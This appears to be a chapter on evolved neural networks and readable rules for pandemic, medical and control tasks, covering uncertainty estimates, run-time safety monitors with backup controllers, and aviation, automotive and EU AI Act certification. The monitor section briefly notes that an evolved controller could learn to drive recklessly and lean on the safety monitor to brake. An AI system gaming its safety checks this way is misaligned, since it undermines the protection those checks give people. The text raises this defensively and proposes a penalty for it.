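The pandemic group estimated its predictor's errors with a method from *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2019), by Xin Qiu, Elliot Meyerson and Risto Miikkulainen. The method fits a Gaussian process to a trained predictor's residuals, which are the differences between the true outcomes and the forecasts. A Gaussian process is a statistical model in which similar cases tend to have similar values, here residuals, and cases are similar here if both their inputs and their forecasts are similar.

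Suppose the predictor forecasts a daily growth factor of 1.05, and its residuals in similar cases averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The method corrects the forecast to 1.03 and gives a 95% range of about 0.97 to 1.09. An official can see from this range that the epidemic might be growing or shrinking.

The researchers tested the method on standard data sets, including one of 515,345 songs used to predict the year of release. Adding the method to a random forest reduced the typical error only from 9.93 to 9.90 years. On 53,500 medical scans, where the task is to locate each image along the body, the error fell from 9.77 to 9.32. A range that reflects the real uncertainty is useful even when the forecast stays the same, so large corrections aren't the method's main purpose.

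The pandemic group tested its ranges only on days that resembled the training data. For a policy unlike any in the records, a Gaussian process has no similar residuals to use, so its range widens, but only to about the ordinary spread of residuals from familiar policies. If the predictor's errors are five times as large for unfamiliar policies, the range will be much too narrow.

### Rules in place of networks

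Another way to make a policy easier to judge is to evolve readable rules instead of a network. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, evolve lists of rules by crossover and mutation. For balancing one pole on a cart, evolution found:

if 0.11 × (cart speed)³ < 0.87 × (pole angle), push left; otherwise push right

Anyone who knows some physics can check this rule. When the cart is still, the rule pushes it left whenever the angle is positive, so the rule can balance the pole only if a positive angle means the pole leans left. Finding a reversed sign in a network's weights would take much longer.

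Shahrzad's group compared evolved rules with evolved networks on two medical tasks. The first task was to choose between two interventions for patients with heart failure. Over ten runs, the predicted death rate averaged 10.8% with the best rules and 10.7% with the best networks, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). The second task was to choose drugs for diabetes patients to avoid readmissions and improve the outcome of their hospital stay. The rules did slightly worse on both goals. Shahrzad's group calls this difference barely significant, which fits the result for hospital-stay outcomes (p = 0.0327) but not the one for readmissions (p = 0.0012).

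All these scores came from predictors, and no patient received the treatments. The heart-failure predictor had a correlation of only 0.33 with the true outcomes, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The diabetes predictor was right about 80% of the time, but it forecast that under the best rules 99% of patients would go home without being readmitted. In the records, 78% of patients went home and 60% avoided readmission. A predictor's errors can inflate the scores of readable rules as easily as those of a network.

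Kodavanti and others started from existing networks. In Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolution looks for rules that give the same answers as a trained network. The networks learned by gradient descent, but since the method only needs their answers, it could be applied to evolved ones too. The researchers trained each network on patients with typical measurements, then also tested it on patients with extreme ones. These are the average accuracies over ten runs when the middle 80% of the data counted as typical:

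| Diagnosis | Network, typical patients | Rules, typical patients | Network, extreme patients | Rules, extreme patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |

Across all nine combinations of disease and data split, the rules were about two percentage points less accurate than the network on typical patients and about five points more accurate on extreme ones. This is a good result if the rules replace the network, but the gain is a concern if they are supposed to explain it, because it shows that the two sometimes disagree. For breast cancer, their accuracies on extreme patients differ so much that they must give different answers for at least 15% of those patients. A doctor who used the rules to understand the network's advice would be misled in those cases.

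The first rule sets were also long, often with about 100 conditions. When the search also rewarded shorter rule sets, the breast cancer rules for this split shrank from 39 conditions to between one and two, with no loss of accuracy on typical patients. In this experiment, Kodavanti's group chose each run's rules by their accuracy on typical patients and then reported that same accuracy, so those figures are probably a little too high, but the results for extreme patients don't have this problem.

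### Can people use these tools to reject bad advice?

Kodavanti and colleagues measured readability by counting conditions and didn't test the rules on readers. Shahrzad's group consulted experts. Emergency physicians found a set of rules for predicting dangerously low blood pressure meaningful, and a domain expert translated the diabetes rules into plain English and judged them a meaningful treatment policy.

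The translation is a good reason for caution, because parts of it contradict the rules. One rule prescribes the drug pioglitazone if

sent by a court ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis

where each feature is 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Patients without a circulatory diagnosis always meet this condition, since both 0 and 1 are at least 0. Patients with one never do, since even 1 is less than 1.045. The expert's version gives the drug to patients who have a circulatory diagnosis, which is the reverse.

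Another rule, for insulin, includes the condition

0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × admitted through emergency

Only Hispanic patients who weren't admitted through emergency fail it. The translation turns this into a requirement that every patient be admitted through emergency, which hides that the rule treats patients differently by ethnicity. The paper presents the same rule as an example of how readable rules reveal possible bias, but discusses only its condition about Asian patients. The written rules made it possible to find these errors, but the people who checked them still missed the errors.

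Neither study gave people a mixture of good and bad recommendations to see which they would reject. Research on automated advice suggests that people may not reliably reject the bad ones. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without it, and many followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them.

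Explanations don't necessarily help people catch a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with advice from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at correcting its large mistakes, than people who couldn't see how it worked. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. Estimating apartment prices is very different from setting pandemic policy, and officials may take more care than paid volunteers, but the same experiment would be easy to run with evolved policies. Half the officials would see the rules or the uncertainty range, and some of the recommendations would be deliberately bad.

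Interactive tools might be more useful because they make people consider alternatives. In the pandemic and land-use demonstrations, users could change a recommendation and see a new forecast, but the forecast came from the same predictor that evolution used to select the policy. An official who suspects a mistake and tries something else will usually see a better forecast for the evolved policy, even if the predictor is wrong. Showing forecasts from an unrelated model alongside the predictor's would make the comparison much more informative.

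### A simple controller in reserve

A program can review a drone's motor commands one by one, which no person could do. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks where the machine is heading. If the machine is about to cross a safe limit, the monitor disconnects the main controller and hands over to a much simpler backup. Some F-16 fighters carry a system like this for human pilots. It keeps predicting whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, and at the last moment it levels the wings and climbs.

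Take a robot that drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second under an evolved network. The backup only brakes. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the brakes could still stop the robot if the network accelerated as hard as possible until the next check. Suppose the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and they then slow it by 2 metres per second squared:

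distance before the next check: 2 · 0.1 + ½ · 1 · 0.1² ≈ 0.21 m

distance while the brakes respond: 2.1 · 0.1 = 0.21 m

braking distance: 2.1²/(2 · 2) ≈ 1.10 m

The total is about 1.52 metres, so the monitor has to take over once the wall is that close. The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the robot would stop in time whether the network had one neuron or three billion weights.

But the robot is now safe only if every other assumption holds. If the floor is wet and the brakes produce only half the assumed deceleration, the robot hits the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. It could also hit the wall if the sensor misjudges the distance or the monitor's program runs late. The engineer now has to solve several problems about sensors, timing and brakes, but each is easier than proving something about a network.

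A reliable backup also makes testing more practical. Suppose the network needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one rescue out of 10,000. The machine then fails about once in 100 million hours. About 30,000 rescues without a failure would be enough to establish the one-in-10,000 rate. The test rescues have to be realistic, though, because whatever makes the network fail, such as a violent gust, may also make the backup fail.

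Evolution can undermine this arrangement if the monitor is active during the search. A network that always drives at full speed and relies on the monitor to brake might score highest, so the fitness function should penalise the network each time the monitor intervenes.

Some machines have no simple backup. A wheeled robot can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The simulated finless rocket would have needed a second guidance system as its backup, and that system would have been nearly as hard to verify as the first.

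Pandemic policy has neither a good monitor nor a backup known to be safe. If infections double every week and take two weeks to show up in the figures, new infections are already four times the reported number. A monitor would therefore have to rely on forecasts, which may be wrong. A strict lockdown, the obvious backup, does serious harm of its own, and no one has verified that it would keep hospitals below capacity from any given starting point. Leaving the previous restrictions in place isn't safe either when the epidemic is growing.

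Land use changes slowly enough to monitor, but the damage from a bad policy can take decades to undo. A government could limit how much cropland each region converts to forest in a year and stop if food prices rise. That would reduce the harm, but stopping wouldn't bring back the lost harvests, and clearing the young forest to grow crops again would release the carbon it had stored.

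## What do safety standards and laws ask for, and can an evolved network comply?

A company usually has to convince an authority or an independent assessor that a flight controller or an emergency shutdown system is safe before selling it. Assessors judge the evidence against written standards, most of which assume that people designed every part for a reason they can state.

### From a requirement to a line of code

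DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. Engineers who follow it refine each requirement in steps until it becomes code. Thrust reversers, for example, slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting the engines' thrust forwards, and could cause a crash if they opened in flight:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The reversers never open in flight. |
| High-level software requirement | The software opens the reversers only when the aircraft is on the ground. |
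| Low-level software requirement | Output "open" only if the left and right wheel switches both read "ground". |
| Code | One "if" statement that checks both switches |
| Tests | Both switches read "ground"; only the left does; only the right does |

An engineer can follow the links in either direction, from a requirement to its code and tests or from a line of code to the requirement it serves. If no requirement explains a line, the developers have to remove it or account for it. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification also covers failed equipment and bad sensor data. So here, someone would have to ask what happens when a wheel switch sticks.

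The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous failures, and level C for major ones, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. Level D covers minor failures, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three tests in the table do this, because changing either switch alone from "ground" to "air" keeps the reversers closed.

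IEC 61508 is the equivalent for industrial equipment and the basis for many specialised standards. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, the strictest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the least strict requires less than one in 100,000. Engineers can calculate how often hardware wears out, but software doesn't wear out, so for software the standard mostly specifies development methods. For example, it recommends tracing requirements through to the design and tests, more strongly at the two strictest levels. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the least strict. This advice covers only that narrow use of AI, so it doesn't help anyone assess a trained controller.

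### Where the argument breaks

The code of a neural network is easy to trace to requirements because it only multiplies, adds and applies activation functions. But the same few lines run whatever the weights are, so a single test can execute every line. Changing a weight from 0.4 to −0.4 might make the aircraft turn the wrong way, yet the tests would cover the code just as well. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and their individual values can't be traced to any requirement.

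A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on this problem since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the committee's draft standard, contrasts conventional software, which people design so that others can explain and audit it, with a learned design that is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly wrote, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that refining requirements step by step may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

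Evolution makes tracing even harder. In supervised learning, where the network learns from examples with known answers, engineers can at least write requirements for the examples, such as including correctly labeled photographs of runways in rain and at dusk. Engineers who evolve a controller usually have only a fitness score, which isn't a specification.

If the search also evolves the structure, the developers can't give a design reason for that either. An engineer who designs an image classifier can justify a convolutional layer because a runway may appear anywhere in the picture. With NEAT, a mutation adds each connection at random. A reviewer might ask why the network in the earlier example has gene 11, the loop from the output back to the hidden neuron. A complete log of the search could show when the connection appeared, in which network, and whether the score rose afterwards, but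 not what the connection is for, or even that it is useful. The developers could delete it and see what changes, but they would then be writing the requirement to fit the design.

The log has some value for certification. If the program saves its random seeds and software versions, and the computers do the arithmetic in the same order, the developers can repeat the search and get exactly the same network. An assessor can then check how the tested network was produced.

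### Europe's new aviation rules

EASA's main idea for learned components is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about requirements. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA keeps requirements for the whole system but accepts that the learned parts need different methods. The developer must show that the network performs well on new data and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the objectives as measurable limits on how much a network's performance can drop on new data, verification against a formal specification, and stable behaviour everywhere the system will operate, including rare cases.

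The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. In October 2026 the main European documents stood as follows:

| Document | Status | Kinds of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Supervised, with initial objectives for unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft published June 2026; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, along with symbolic AI |
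| EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed in March; replies pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised |
| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Supervised |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend its proposed AI rules to reinforcement learning. A further proposal will then apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

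The joint committee's standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The committee had planned to publish it in June 2026, but one ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft. Its scope is "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode". Most evolved networks are non-adaptive, meaning that they no longer change once in use, but those that learned from a score in a simulator were not trained in supervised mode. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and its study of what the standard would need to cover it is due in mid-2027.

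Neither organisation is ready to accept learned components in the most critical functions. The draft standard covers functions only up to level C. EASA will at first accept supervised networks only up to level C and unsupervised ones only at level D. For air traffic systems, which use different scales, EASA's limit is stricter than the committee's, so the standard could cover a network that is too critical for EASA.

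Adding a reliable backup might not get around these limits. Aviation rules sometimes let developers build one part to a less strict standard because an independent part would catch its failure. For now, EASA doesn't want developers to do this for items inside a machine learning component. Putting an evolved network behind a simple monitor could therefore bring less regulatory benefit, even where the monitor makes the machine safer.

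### Would an evolved network be in scope?

If evolution chooses only the structure and gradient descent trains the weights on labelled examples, as with AmoebaNet-A, the result is a supervised network. The draft standard should cover it, but the developers would still have to justify the structure.

Reinforcement learning is the closest category for a controller that evolved in a simulator. EASA describes it as an agent practising in an environment and improving by trial and error. That description mostly fits neuroevolution too, except that selection replaces whole networks instead of updating one. EASA could reasonably treat the two alike, since both depend on a simulator and a score. If it does, Issue 02 excludes the controller, because it states that "Reinforcement learning approaches will be further addressed in a next update", and Issue 03 would include it.

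Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines machine learning as algorithms that improve as they are exposed to data, but puts "search and optimisation methods" under logic- and knowledge-based AI. An evolved network is a neural network produced by a search method, so it could fall under either category, or under the hybrid category for mixtures of the two.

The amount of human control also matters. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or act under a person's full oversight, but not systems that act alone. A network that suggested a landing speed to a pilot would meet this condition, but one that landed a drone with nobody watching would not.

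Developers could try to bring an evolved controller into scope by training a second network to imitate it. The copy would learn from labelled examples, so it would count as supervised and satisfy the wording of the scope. But the labels would only record what the evolved controller did, and someone would still have to show that its actions were right. The ACAS Xu networks are also copies, but engineers computed the tables they imitate from an explicit model.

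A better option for simple tasks is to evolve readable rules, then write the chosen rule into the requirements. The one-line rule for balancing a pole could become an ordinary low-level requirement, with code and tests that trace to it. Engineers would have to justify the rule from physics, as they would if a colleague had suggested it. EASA's conference paper supports a similar principle for AI-based tools, which may not need their own approval if people fully and independently verify their output. This approach works only when the output is simple enough to verify fully.

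A product outside a standard's scope can still be legal. EASA can agree on special conditions for a single project. The applicant then has no accepted method to follow and must propose what evidence would be good enough, which usually adds cost and uncertainty.

### Road vehicles

For cars, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full international standard. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning in general, not only supervised learning, so an evolved controller for a car would probably be in scope.

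ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, adds to the older standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. A developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data sets and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For an evolved controller, the simulator and its test scenarios would replace much of the data. The developer would therefore have to show that they resemble real driving closely enough, and that the controller hasn't evolved to rely on the differences.

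### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The standards above deal with engineering evidence, whereas the EU AI Act is a law whose requirements depend mostly on what a system is for. The Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include evolved networks, and the Act has no separate category for them.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under listed EU laws, as many machines and medical devices do. The other is to have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems have several duties:

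| Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data that are as free of errors as possible |
| Documentation | Describe the design, the reasons for the main choices, what the system optimises and how it was tested |
| Records | Make the system log events automatically |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach a level suited to the purpose and cope with errors and faults |
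| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |

None of these duties requires a proof or a reason for every weight, so an evolved network could comply more easily with the Act than with DO-178C. A developer can easily document what the system optimises, because the fitness function defines it exactly. The main design choices are harder to explain if they came from mutation, but the developer could say why they chose the search method and its settings.

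The data duty is less clear. It applies in full to systems that developers train with data, but covers only the test data for systems made without training. Evolution against a simulator built from physical equations uses no historical examples, so a developer might claim the lighter duty. But the search still fits the weights to simulated cases, which looks very much like training. If the surrogate learned from historical records, as in the pandemic work, it would be hard to argue that the full duty doesn't apply.

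A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products. Most of the duties don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, sector regulators have to build them into their own rules. EASA's first proposed rules do this for aviation, according to the agency's page on the proposal.

### A controller for a power grid

Suppose a grid operator in the EU evolves a neural network in a simulator to keep the grid stable. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity, so it covers this network only if the network is a safety component.

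An evolved network that disconnects some customers when a power grid's frequency drops too far, to prevent a general blackout, is almost certainly a safety component under the EU AI Act. The answer is uncertain for a network that decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad enough decision could cause a blackout. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that protect it and aren't needed for it to function. A grid can't function without balancing supply and demand, which suggests that a routine balancing controller is not a safety component, even though its failure could do more damage than the failure of many devices that are.

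If the controller is high-risk under the Act, the operator could probably comply. The operator would have to document the fitness score and the simulated faults, record every command and test the network on failures that were not used in the search. The Act lets providers of this kind of system carry out the assessment themselves. Oversight would be difficult because some commands would take effect too quickly for anyone to approve them. The engineers in the control room would therefore need clear warnings and a way to switch to a conventional controller, which would have to be ready at all times, with staff who still know how to use it.

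### An adviser for a health ministry

If a health ministry used an evolved network like those in the pandemic study to recommend when to close schools and workplaces, the network probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act, even though its advice could affect millions of lives. Annex III doesn't list advice about a whole population. In health, it mainly covers decisions about particular people, such as whether someone is eligible for a public healthcare service or how urgently an emergency patient needs help.

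Small changes in how the ministry uses the network could change whether it counts as high-risk. It would be high-risk if the ministry used it to decide which patients qualify for a scarce treatment. A recommendation on how many hospital beds each region should get is harder to classify, because it affects people's access to care without evaluating any of them individually. Software that recommended treatments for individual patients might also count as a medical device, which has its own rules.

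A listed use can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. A ministry might argue this for any advisory system, since an official makes the final choice. The argument would be weak if officials nearly always accepted the system's recommendation, and it fails if the system profiles individuals.

A ministry could follow the high-risk duties voluntarily, and the documentation, logs and oversight would all be useful. The data duty would protect the public less than it seems to, because even if records of past closures are accurate and representative, a predictor trained on them can still be wrong because of confounding. The human oversight duty addresses a known weakness by requiring providers to help people stay aware that they tend to rely too much on automated advice.

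### Has anyone certified one?

A search in October 2026 found no certified safety-critical product that contains an evolved neural network. The search could have missed one, because manufacturers seldom publish how they trained a component, certification files are usually confidential, and a company may have evolved a small controller years ago and had it assessed as ordinary software.

Learned components of any kind are still new in this area. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects EASA to first approve systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, then systems that detect other aircraft. Most examples on Waller's slides also involve computer vision, where labelled pictures are available and supervised learning is the obvious choice.

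Engineers have used evolved designs in demanding applications when they could test the finished object directly. In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites flew with small antennas whose bent-wire shape came from an evolutionary search. The engineers could measure each antenna's signal on the ground before launch and didn't need to explain its shape. This is a limited precedent for neural networks in safety-critical use, because the evolved part was an antenna and the satellites carried no people.
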